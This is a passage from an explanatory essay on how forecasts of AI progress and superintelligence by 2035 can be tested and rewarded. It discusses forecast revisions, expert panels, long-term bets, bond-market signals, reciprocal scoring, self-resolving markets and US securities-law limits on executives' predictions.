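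The test works better on large collections of forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to forecasts that more than 3,000 people made about nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that the forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. People who revised their forecasts a lot for one event tended to do so for others. Prices on a large sports betting market passed the test once the researchers had removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

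### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, is a good case to examine because it revises its dates often and gives its reasons. Its forecasts moved later during 2025, then earlier in the first months of 2026, as the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains. The main milestone is an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

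Newspapers made the earlier delay look larger than it was. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complained that The Guardian, The Washington Post and others had compared the year it previously considered most likely with a new median. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the median comes after the most likely year, so this comparison shows a delay even if the forecast hasn't changed.

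The changes can't be put straight into Augenblick and Rabin's test, because they are changes in dates. A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, which limits how much it can reasonably move, but a date has no such limits. For expected values, the rule is that the average squared movement equals the average reduction in variance. If someone's expected date has a standard deviation of four years, the variance is 16. Moving the date 1.5 years later and then 1.5 years earlier adds up to a movement of 4.5, which is well within what that forecaster could expect to learn. (The group gives medians, for which the rule holds only approximately.)

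A forecast date can also keep moving later without bias. If an event that hasn't happened yet always has a 6.7% chance of happening in the next year, the median forecast is always ten years away, so the date moves a year later every year until the event happens. AI researchers who have said "20 years" for decades may have been consistent, but they probably learned little about the timing over those decades.

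The reasons for the revisions are more informative than the pattern. The group had added new models to its data and switched to METR's new set of tasks, on which progress looks faster. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time it takes METR's task time horizon to double from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% horizon that he thinks an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a doubling time of four months, this last change accounts for about six months of the total shift of about a year and a half.

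That may be sensible learning, but it also lowers the requirement after a good result. To judge whether the change is even-handed, we would need to know whether a disappointing model would have made him raise the requirement. The group also changed its method in August 2026. Its forecasts now assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down, so a difference from earlier dates may partly reflect the new assumption.

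A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asked whether another year of data should make the group less uncertain. The group replied that its uncertainty should fall on average, "or else we're messing something up", but could easily rise, particularly if progress looks slow. Augenblick and Rabin's result implies the same.

### How LEAP's answers changed

In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the LEAP panel forecast how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040, using Nate Silver's ten-level scale. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who took part both times, so a change in membership can't explain the difference. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25.

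Of the 264 experts and superforecasters, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer. About 15% (roughly 40 people) rose by more than one level, and 11% (roughly 29) fell by more than one. If each of these people had been equally likely to move up or down, a split at least this uneven would occur more than one time in five. The rise in the averages may still be real, but the panellists all saw the same nine months of AI news, so their revisions are closer to one observation than to 264 independent ones.

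The institute could test the panel properly by continuing to survey it. Each panellist gives a probability for every level, and Augenblick and Rabin's equality also holds when movement and uncertainty are added up over several possible outcomes. If the average rises again in each of the next few surveys, the next rise will be predictable, which would mean the panel is reacting too slowly.

Changes in survey forecasts are harder to interpret when different people respond each time. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. Many more researchers answered the second survey, so some of the shift may reflect who replied.

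### Probabilities that have to fit together

Some mistakes are visible as soon as a forecaster answers related questions. The chance of an event by 2035 can't be lower than its chance by 2030. It also can't be lower than the chance of a milestone multiplied by the chance of the event given that milestone. McCaslin and colleagues built this second rule into their survey software, which prompted people to revise answers that broke it.

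Forecasters should also give the same answer to two phrasings of one question, but Sarma and colleagues note that rephrasing can shift AI researchers' dates by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. A shift that large is a reason for caution about any single date, and it can be detected before 2035.

The nuclear and border forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues studied suggest that forecasters whose probabilities are consistent across time periods tend to be more accurate. If the annual risk is constant, a 20% chance over five years implies 36% over ten and 67% over 25. Most people who gave 10% or more for the shortest period raised their forecasts too little for longer ones. The nuclear experts came closest to the formula and were the more accurate group on nuclear questions. This is only weak evidence, since the risk may have changed over time, and a forecaster can be consistent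 about a probability that is far too high.

Forecasters can also agree on a number for incompatible reasons. In an example from Tetlock and colleagues, one person in 1997 gives North Korea's government a 20% chance of surviving ten years and a 90% chance of building a bomb if it does. Another person gives 90% and 20%. Both therefore see an 18% chance that the government survives and builds a bomb, but if it does survive the ten years, the first person should put the chance of a bomb at 90% and the second at 20%. Two people who give the same chance of an economic transformation by 2035 might likewise disagree about whether superintelligence will exist and what it would do.

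### Getting rivals to agree on a test

Tetlock and colleagues propose *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree design a test together. Each side must first explain the other's arguments to the other's satisfaction. They then agree on which excuses they may make afterwards and how far each possible result should change their minds. Outside reviewers grade both sides on how forcefully they dismiss unwelcome results and whether they propose new, testable ideas. The worst grades go to anyone who backs out of the agreement without offering a testable reason. Tetlock and colleagues admit that the grading is subjective, because reviewers may disagree about whether a response is dogmatic or reasonable.

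The Forecasting Research Institute tried a collaboration of this kind on AI risk with 22 people, some worried and some sceptical. Neither group changed its views much. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the two groups mostly wanted to know different things. The worried group's most informative questions were about *alignment*, whether developers can make AI pursue the goals they intend. The sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful AI. Theoretical arguments generally didn't persuade them, but they said real demonstrations would change their minds.

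The answers to questions about such demonstrations can therefore change both groups' views. The sceptics should worry more if AI shows a dangerous ability by 2030, and the worried group should worry less if years of progress pass without it. McCaslin and colleagues also have a measure for choosing such questions, the *value of discrimination*, which is how much two people expect the answer to narrow their disagreement. It can be negative, because some answers would widen the disagreement.

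Discussion without an agreed test has done no better. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side in the 2022 tournament materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Scientists who have taken part in adversarial collaborations in their own fields report slightly better results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated.

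Part of the difficulty may be that rival forecasters divide the problem differently, so no list of shared questions captures what each of them thinks. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* suggests taking the other person's model of the problem and filling in your own probabilities. If the final answers still differ, they can at least see which step causes the difference.

### Do early milestones predict the outcome?

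Sceptics can object that AI might pass every early milestone and still be far from superintelligence. Epoch AI makes a related point in its analysis of a survey in which people predicted AI progress in 2025. People may expect test scores to rise quickly but human-level AI to come late, because they think the scores are a poor guide to it. A high score in 2028 wouldn't surprise them, so it wouldn't give them a reason to change when they expect human-level AI.

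How serious this is depends on the milestone. Suppose an optimist gives superintelligence by 2035 an 80% chance and a sceptic gives it 10%. The table uses invented probabilities to show how three possible milestones for 2028 could be used to test these forecasts.

| Milestone by the end of 2028 | Optimist | Sceptic | If AI passes | If AI misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A near-perfect score on a current written test | 95% | 90% | 1.06 to 1 for the optimist | 2 to 1 for the sceptic |
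| 90% of the Remote Labor Index's original projects | 80% | 50% | 1.6 to 1 for the optimist | 2.5 to 1 for the sceptic |
| Beating leading specialists in 10 of 20 fields | 70% | 15% | 4.7 to 1 for the optimist | 2.8 to 1 for the sceptic |

If an AI passes the written test, the two forecasters will learn almost nothing, because both expected it to pass. The third milestone is much better, partly because it measures the same thing as the final question. An AI can't beat specialists in 18 fields without first beating them in 10, so if it is still well short of 10 near the deadline, the optimist's forecast is probably wrong. Reaching the milestone is weaker evidence about 2035, because the last eight fields may be much harder than the first ten. Early milestones are therefore more useful for showing that a forecast is too fast than for confirming it.

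The objection doesn't rule out test scores entirely. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores than people who expected it later, so the scores distinguish the two groups to some extent.

In late 2025, the median expert in the LEAP survey predicted that the best AI would score 33% on a hard programming test, LiveCodeBench Pro, by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early. A reader pointed out that the jump was smaller than it sounds, because GPT-5.2 had solved five of 15 problems and earlier models had together solved three.

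By the following spring, the experts had raised their average rating of AI's effect on society by only 0.2 of a level since the previous summer. They may have reasonably thought that a programming test is weak evidence about society in 2040, or they may have been slow to change their minds. The institute hadn't asked them beforehand how much such a result would matter, so it is impossible to tell which.

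## Giving forecasters a reason to be accurate about 2035

Forecasters who are wrong about next month's inflation find out next month, but those who are wrong about AI in 2035 may have changed careers by then, and most readers will have forgotten the forecast. Prizes for accuracy also motivate forecasters less when the payment is years away. At 4% interest, $1,000 paid in nine years is worth about $700 today, and less if the organisation offering it might close first.

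The reward for doing more research is much smaller than the prize. Suppose a tournament will pay each forecaster $1,000 × (1 − Brier score) at the end of 2035. A forecaster would say 50% without any research, and the correct probability, 70%, after a week of reading. The reading improves the expected score by (0.7 − 0.5)², or 0.04, which is worth $40 in 2035 and $28 today. Because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, forecasters have no incentive to misreport their beliefs, but $28 gives them little incentive to spend a week improving them.

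Reputation can give forecasters a reason to be accurate if people know who made each forecast and someone eventually checks it. Muehlhauser notes in his review for Open Philanthropy that the experts in Tetlock's first large study knew their scores would be anonymous. Open Philanthropy's staff put their names to forecasts that colleagues can see, but forecasting is a minor part of their jobs.

A forecast about 2035 can benefit the forecaster long before anyone can check it. A company can more easily fund data centres and recruit staff if investors and job candidates believe superintelligence is near. Charities that warn about AI can raise more money if donors think there is little time left. A lobbyist opposing regulation might say that AI is too immature to regulate, or that regulation would slow development and let a rival country win the race.

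Someone who sincerely expects superintelligence by 2035 has good reason to raise money for it, so these incentives don't make the forecasts false. But forecasters are rewarded if people believe them now, even if they turn out to be wrong. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. They also treat investment in AI as a useful signal, because investors have money at risk. That seems fair when people invest their own savings, but less so when executives spend other people's money.

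### Forecasts that help themselves come true

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year. He predicted that this would continue for ten more years, taking chips from about 64 components to about 65,000. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years. "Moore's law" then roughly held for decades, making it one of the most successful long-range forecasts in technology.

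Moore's forecast also helped to organise the industry. From the 1990s, chip companies jointly published roadmaps of what chips should be like in each future year. Their suppliers of machines, chemicals and design software planned around those dates, because they would lose sales if they were late and have no customers if they were early. Moore himself came to call his law a self-fulfilling prophecy.

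Believing a forecast wasn't enough to make it come true, though. Intel had the same motives and much the same engineers when it expected the design behind its Pentium 4 processor to reach about 10 gigahertz, but the design stopped at 3.8 because the chips got too hot.

Predictions of superintelligence could help make themselves come true, like Moore's law, by persuading investors to pay for more chips and students to become AI researchers. A forecast that came true this way would still score well, but the score wouldn't show whether the forecast would have been right if nobody had acted on it.

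A warning can help prevent the outcome it predicts. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that someone will use AI to start a pandemic by 2035, and governments respond by stockpiling vaccines and restricting access to dangerous models. If no pandemic happens, the forecaster gets a bad score for a warning that may have saved lives. The forecaster could give separate probabilities for whether or not governments act, but only the one whose condition is met can be scored.

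Zhang and colleagues want their proposed forecasting system to record which forecasts influenced which others. If a forecast came true, anyone whose earlier forecast contributed to it would get a share of the reward. This would give people a reason to publish useful ideas early, although it could also reward someone for being widely copied.

### Kapor and Kurzweil's wager

Betting gives forecasters a reason to be accurate. Long Bets, a website run by the Long Now Foundation, has hosted long-term bets since 2002. According to *Bet 1* (2002), Mitch Kapor predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Ray Kurzweil bet against him. The $20,000 stakes will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. *The Million Dollar Long Bet* explains that the money goes to charity to avoid laws against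 gambling.

The rules in Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, are unusually detailed:

1. A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or name someone to fill it, and those two members choose the third. The foundation chooses if they can't agree.
2. The committee picks three judges, and three people for the computer to compete against.
3. Each judge exchanges text messages with the computer and with each of the three people, for two hours apiece. That makes 24 hours of interviews.
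4. Each judge says which of the four are human, and ranks them from least to most human.
5. The computer passes if at least two judges think it is human and its median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

Even these rules leave a lot for the committee to settle. Each session includes at least three rounds of interviews, but no rule sets how many the computer has to pass. Kurzweil can call for sessions before the final one in 2029 if he finds the money, though the foundation can refuse further early sessions after two. He wins if a computer passes any one session. If a computer had a 20% chance of passing each session, independently, three sessions would give it a 49% chance of passing at least once.

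The definition of a human is now outdated. It excludes anyone whose intelligence has been enhanced by machine intelligence, including by "the use of an external computer", which, read literally, might disqualify a judge who had learned anything from a chatbot.

The bet was still open in April 2026. A trader on the prediction market *AGI When?* cites an experiment in which people chose GPT-4.5 as the real person 73% of the time, but those conversations lasted only five minutes. A two-hour conversation gives a judge much more time to find something odd. Even so, in October 2025 Metaculus users gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass, in answer to Barnett's (2020) question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*.

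### Two bets that have been settled

In 1968, the year Simon and Newell's chess prediction expired, the Scottish chess master David Levy bet several AI researchers, including John McCarthy, that no computer would beat him in a match by 1978. The stakes grew to £1,250. Levy played the best program of the day in August 1978 and won 3½ to 1½.

Nobody could dispute the result of Levy's bet, because no panel has to interpret a chess match. But British prices had roughly tripled since 1968, so the money had lost about two thirds of its value. Levy was right only about the deadline, since he lost all four games to a later program in 1989.

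The second bet was much harder to judge. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader $100 that within three years an image generator would correctly draw at least three of five odd scenes, one of which was an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. He declared victory after three months, but withdrew the claim when readers objected that the pictures didn't really match the descriptions. He won in 2025 with images from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The bet made both sides look closely at the evidence, but it also gave Alexander a reason to judge the images generously.

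### What it costs to lock up a stake

Suppose two people each put $1,000 into an account that pays no interest, and whoever is right about superintelligence in 2035 takes the $2,000 nine years later. Either of them could have earned 4% a year elsewhere and ended up with

$1,000 × 1.04⁹ ≈ $1,423.

A bettor with probability p of winning expects $2,000 × p, so the bet breaks even when p is 1,423/2,000, or about 71%. The same is true for the other side, so both will accept only if one puts the chance of superintelligence above 71% and the other below 29%. Two people who put it at 65% and 35% would both decline the bet, even though they disagree strongly.

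Higher interest rates make this worse. EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026) reported that ten-year US government bonds yielded 5.07% in early December. At that rate, the break-even chance is 78%.

*Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* compares the stakes on Long Bets with what the same money might earn in a stock index fund, and concludes that the site works badly as a prediction market. An obvious remedy is to invest the stakes. The investor Warren Buffett did this in his ten-year bet that an index fund would beat a group of hedge funds. The two sides together put in about $640,000, and the winning charity received $2.2 million.

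Bettors can also keep their money until the bet ends and trust each other to pay, as in the largest recent bet on AI. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, which five people agreed in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 on an economic explosion in the United States by the end of 2033, and the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person staked $240,000 against it. MacAskill's side wins if real GDP per person in any quarter is at least 15% above the highest level reached a year or more earlier, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count.

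The amounts rise with inflation, and nobody has to set money aside. In return, everyone takes the risk that the losers won't pay.

### When winning makes the money less useful

At odds of 4 to 1, MacAskill's side breaks even if the chance of explosive growth is 20%. This assumes that a dollar is as useful to the winner as to the loser. But if AI makes everyone much richer, MacAskill's side will collect the money when they need it least.

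If v is the value of a dollar in the fast-growing world compared with the ordinary one, the break-even probability is

1 / (1 + 4v).

If v is one half, which is reasonable if the winners have become twice as rich, the break-even probability rises to 33%. If v is a quarter, it is 50%. So someone who thinks explosive growth has a 40% chance might sensibly refuse a bet that seems to break even at only 20%.

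The bias might also run the other way. In the model in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), wealth becomes especially valuable before transformative AI arrives, and households accept lower returns to get more of it. If AI takes over most work and people who already own capital then do far better than everyone else, winnings paid out beforehand could be worth more than their face value. That makes it hard to infer a probability from the odds of any bet on transformation.

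Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct. In 2017 Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky got around this by paying the pessimist, Yudkowsky, up front. Caplan gave him $100. If unaligned AI hasn't ended the world by January 2030, Yudkowsky has to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation.

For Caplan this is a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, and it gives Yudkowsky money while he can still use it. If Yudkowsky could otherwise borrow at 4% above inflation, the $200 repayment would be worth about $120 in 2017, so he comes out ahead if he thinks the chance of doom is above 17%. Paying in advance would also work for a bet on enormous wealth, since the person who expects it would get the money before it lost its value. But the person who pays first has to trust the other for years, and $100 is a small sum for either of them to lose.

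### What interest rates might reveal

Bond investors have far more money at stake than these bettors, and bond prices change every day. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that those prices could reveal when investors expect transformative AI.

The reasoning starts with why people save. Someone who expects to be far richer in 2040 has little reason to save for 2040 and may prefer to borrow and spend now. Someone who expects AI to kill everybody before then has no reason to save for it either. Both therefore need a higher interest rate to persuade them to lend. The standard formula for the *real interest rate*, the rate after subtracting inflation, is

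r = ρ + γg + m.

Here ρ measures impatience, g is the expected growth of people's spending, γ is how quickly an extra dollar loses value to them as they get richer, and m is the yearly chance of extinction. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3%. If growth rises to 30%, the rate rises to 31%.

Investors can't be certain that growth will take off, so the rate they accept on a long bond depends on how likely they think that is. The table uses the same numbers and assumes that growth either stays at 2% or jumps to 30% at the end of 2035.

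| Chance of the jump | Real rate on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10.6% |

A 20% chance of the biggest economic change in history adds only 0.7 percentage points to the bond's yield, because the bond's price is an average over the futures with and without that change, and nearly all of its value comes from the future without it. Replacing the economic change with extinction gives almost the same figures.

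Chow and colleagues have some evidence for the link between interest rates and growth. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, faster growth tended to follow higher real rates over the next 10 to 20 years. Survey data from 89 countries gave similar results. Real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low at the start of 2023, so Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or investors were badly wrong.

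Rates have since risen. In August 2026 the US government sold 30-year inflation-protected bonds at a real rate of 2.973%, the highest in nearly 25 years, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). The ten-year real rate was 2.91% in early December.

There are explanations for this other than AI. Tipswatch attributes most of the year's rise to an inflation shock, and Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows jumps after the "Liberation Day" tariffs and the start of the US–Iran war. The gap between long and medium-term rates also looks too small for AI to be the cause, because a transformation around 2035 should raise 30-year rates much more than ten-year ones. The ordinary 30-year rate was 5.295% in late November, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026), only about 0.2 percentage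 points above the ten-year rate a week or so later.

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, tested whether AI news explains the rise in the natural rate, the real short-term rate that would remain once temporary shocks had passed. The natural rate has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. They added up its changes in the three days around each of 26 AI model releases. If AI news had caused the rise, the total should have been positive, but it was between −0.23 and −0.35 percentage points. They call the overall rise a puzzle.

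Their method would miss AI news that reached investors on other days. Their four models also give estimates of the natural rate that differ by about one percentage point, which is more than a 20% chance of transformation would add according to the table. So even if the theory is right, the level of interest rates can't show whether investors have dismissed transformative AI or give it a one in five chance.

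### Why might AI news lower interest rates?

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, also found that rates fell. They examined 30 AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025, and some long-term rates dropped by more than 0.1 percentage points and stayed lower for about six weeks. The drops came mostly around releases after which Metaculus users predicted an earlier date for AGI. So investors seem to respond to news about AI progress, but rates move in the opposite direction from what Chow and colleagues would predict.

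In the simplest model, this means a typical release made investors expect slightly less growth, or a slightly lower chance of extinction or unlimited abundance. That seems an odd response to good news about AI, and Andrews and Farboodi list other possible explanations. AI might enrich people who save a lot, which would increase demand for safe bonds. It might also improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer.

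In a model described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero because the gains don't reach everyone equally. People who own shares get richer, while those who might lose their income to AI want safe assets. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes a different objection, that the effect on saving depends on the kind of growth. If AI mostly gives people more of what they already buy, they have less reason to save. If it creates new things they would badly want, such as an extra 20 years of healthy life, they might save more.

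The effect on rates also seems to depend on the kind of AI. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that rates fell after releases of closed models and rose after releases of models that anyone can download. Because so many effects push rates in different directions, neither low rates in 2023 nor high rates in 2026 are good evidence about when AI will transform the economy.

However, bonds can reward a forecaster sooner than a bet can. An investor who expects transformation in 2035 could sell long-term bonds short now and profit in 2029, if other investors had by then come to expect it too and the theory held. This would reward the investor for predicting what other people will believe, and researchers have built scoring schemes on the same idea.

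### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal scoring* pays forecasters for predicting what another skilled group will say. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, describe how it works:

1. The organiser recruits people with good forecasting records and divides them into two teams that can't communicate.
2. Both teams get the same question, such as the chance of superintelligence by 2035.
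3. Members discuss the evidence within their own team, and then each person predicts the median forecast of the other team.
4. The organiser pays each person according to the squared distance between that prediction and the other team's actual median. Smaller distances earn more.

Forecasters can be scored before 2035 on how closely they predict another team's forecast. If they think that team is careful and well informed, their best guess at its answer is also their best guess at the truth, so they have a reason to do the research.

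Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers could be checked. They randomly assigned forecasters to reciprocal scoring, an ordinary proper scoring rule, or a control group with no reward for accuracy. The two rewarded groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the control group. In a second study, highly accurate forecasters estimated, under reciprocal scoring, how 13 government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. Their estimates converged, and the researchers judged that the policy ranking based on them held up well in hindsight.

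These results are encouraging, but neither study involved waiting ten years for an answer. The first shows that reciprocal scoring can make people try as hard as ordinary scoring does, though not that effort is enough to forecast something like superintelligence. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, who proposed using the method on existential risks in 2022, acknowledge that any gains in accuracy might be confined to the next one to five years.

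The forecasters might also agree on something other than the truth. In an example from the 2021 paper, three people estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could all do serious modelling and say 500 million, all do a quick search and say 100 million, or all say zero without doing any research. Each of these outcomes is stable, because anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize. The researchers propose including someone who the others know will always do the modelling.

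Another problem is that a forecaster who finds an obscure but important study has a reason to ignore it if the other team won't have seen it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams to reduce this risk. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the study, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

Large teams don't help when everyone makes the same mistake. Superforecasters put the chance of AI gold at the Mathematical Olympiad at 2.3%, and AI then reached that standard. Suppose two teams of superforecasters had answered that question under reciprocal scoring, both with a median of 2.3%, and one member privately believed 40%. Reporting 40% would have brought a penalty of (0.40 − 0.023)², or 0.14, while repeating the consensus would have brought none. That member would have had an incentive to hide the better forecast, even though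 its penalty when scored against the actual outcome would have been 0.36, compared with 0.95 for the consensus.

The LEAP question about which scenario panellists will choose in 2030 carries the same risk, because it rewards predictions of a vote.

### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, try to solve part of this by having people forecast one at a time, with each person seeing all the earlier forecasts. After each forecast the market closes with a fixed probability, so nobody knows in advance who will be last. If that probability is 5%, the market lasts for about 20 forecasts on average.

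The final forecast is then used in place of the actual outcome. Everyone except the last few forecasters is paid according to how much closer they moved the market to that forecast, as measured by the logarithmic score. The last few get a flat fee because their forecasts would have too much influence on the result.

Suppose the market stands at 50%, you move it to 60%, and the final forecast is 70%. Your payment is proportional to

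0.7 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.061.

If the final forecast is 40%, the same move loses you about 0.061. The final forecast is a sensible stand-in for the truth because the last person has seen everybody's forecast and so should know the most.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that all the forecasters reason perfectly, start from the same beliefs, and each have evidence that is independent of the others' once the true answer is fixed. AI forecasters fall far short of the last condition. If 20 people have all looked at the same METR graph, and the graph is misleading, the twentieth will confirm the error and the market will reward the other 19 for it.

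The paper has no experiment, and it describes tests of similar schemes as few and mixed. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) discusses one apparent success, a market that correctly predicted 75% of the results when scientists repeated earlier studies. The repeat studies took so long that the organisers paid traders according to the final prices. But the traders had expected payment based on the real results, so their accuracy doesn't show how they would have traded if they had known. The review argues that the market would then have been a bubble, with prices that depended only on what people thought others would pay.

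A partial solution is to mix the two kinds of reward. An organiser could pay part of the prize now for agreement with a skilled group, part in 2028 and 2031 for accurate forecasts of milestones, and the rest in 2035. Forecasters who disagreed with the group would earn less at first but could make up the difference later if they were right.

### Can anyone sue over a bad forecast?

Company leaders have a reason to be accurate that other forecasters lack, because investors can sue them for misleading statements. But in 1995 the US Congress limited these lawsuits by creating a *safe harbour* for forward-looking statements, which covers plans, projections and expectations from companies already listed on the stock market. It blocks a private lawsuit if the company labelled the statement as forward-looking and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the investors can't prove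 that the speaker actually knew the statement was false.

Either condition is enough. The federal appeals court that covers California has held that adequate warnings protect a forecast regardless of what the speaker privately believed. The warnings must be specific, so a general one such as "results may vary" does not qualify.

In April 2019, for example, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it didn't. Shareholders sued over this and other statements about the company's driving software, and in September 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed their complaint. She treated statements about Tesla's plans as protected forward-looking statements, and found that the shareholders hadn't adequately shown that the other statements were false or that Musk knew they were false.

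Statements about the present get less protection. In a separate case, another judge in the same court let Tesla's customers sue over its claim that their cars already had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. A company therefore takes less legal risk by saying that AI will surpass all humans by 2035 than by exaggerating what its current model can do.

The 1995 law's safe harbour doesn't cover initial public offerings, in which a company sells shares to the public for the first time. Buyers can sue over a false statement in the prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them, though judges may still excuse a forecast that came with specific warnings. The table compares three places where an executive might make the same prediction.

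| Where the prediction appears | Covered by the 1995 safe harbour? | Who could sue |
|---|---|---|
| A listed company's call with investors | Yes, with specific warnings | Shareholders, who would probably lose |
| The prospectus for a first sale of shares | No | Buyers of the shares, without proving intent |
| An essay by the head of a private company | No | Only people who bought or sold the company's securities, and they must prove fraud |

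Anthropic has published in the last two settings. Amodei wrote his essays while the company was private, and a reader who chose a career or a pension because of the essays' predictions about biology or powerful AI would have no claim against him. Under US rules, a statement also generally doesn't count as part of the sales pitch for an offering if it was made more than 30 days before the company filed and doesn't mention the offering.

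The 2026 prospectus gives a figure for Claude's share of Anthropic's code that the company had already measured, and investors could sue if it were false. When Amodei's earlier prediction of 90% turned out wrong, he faced only some mockery.
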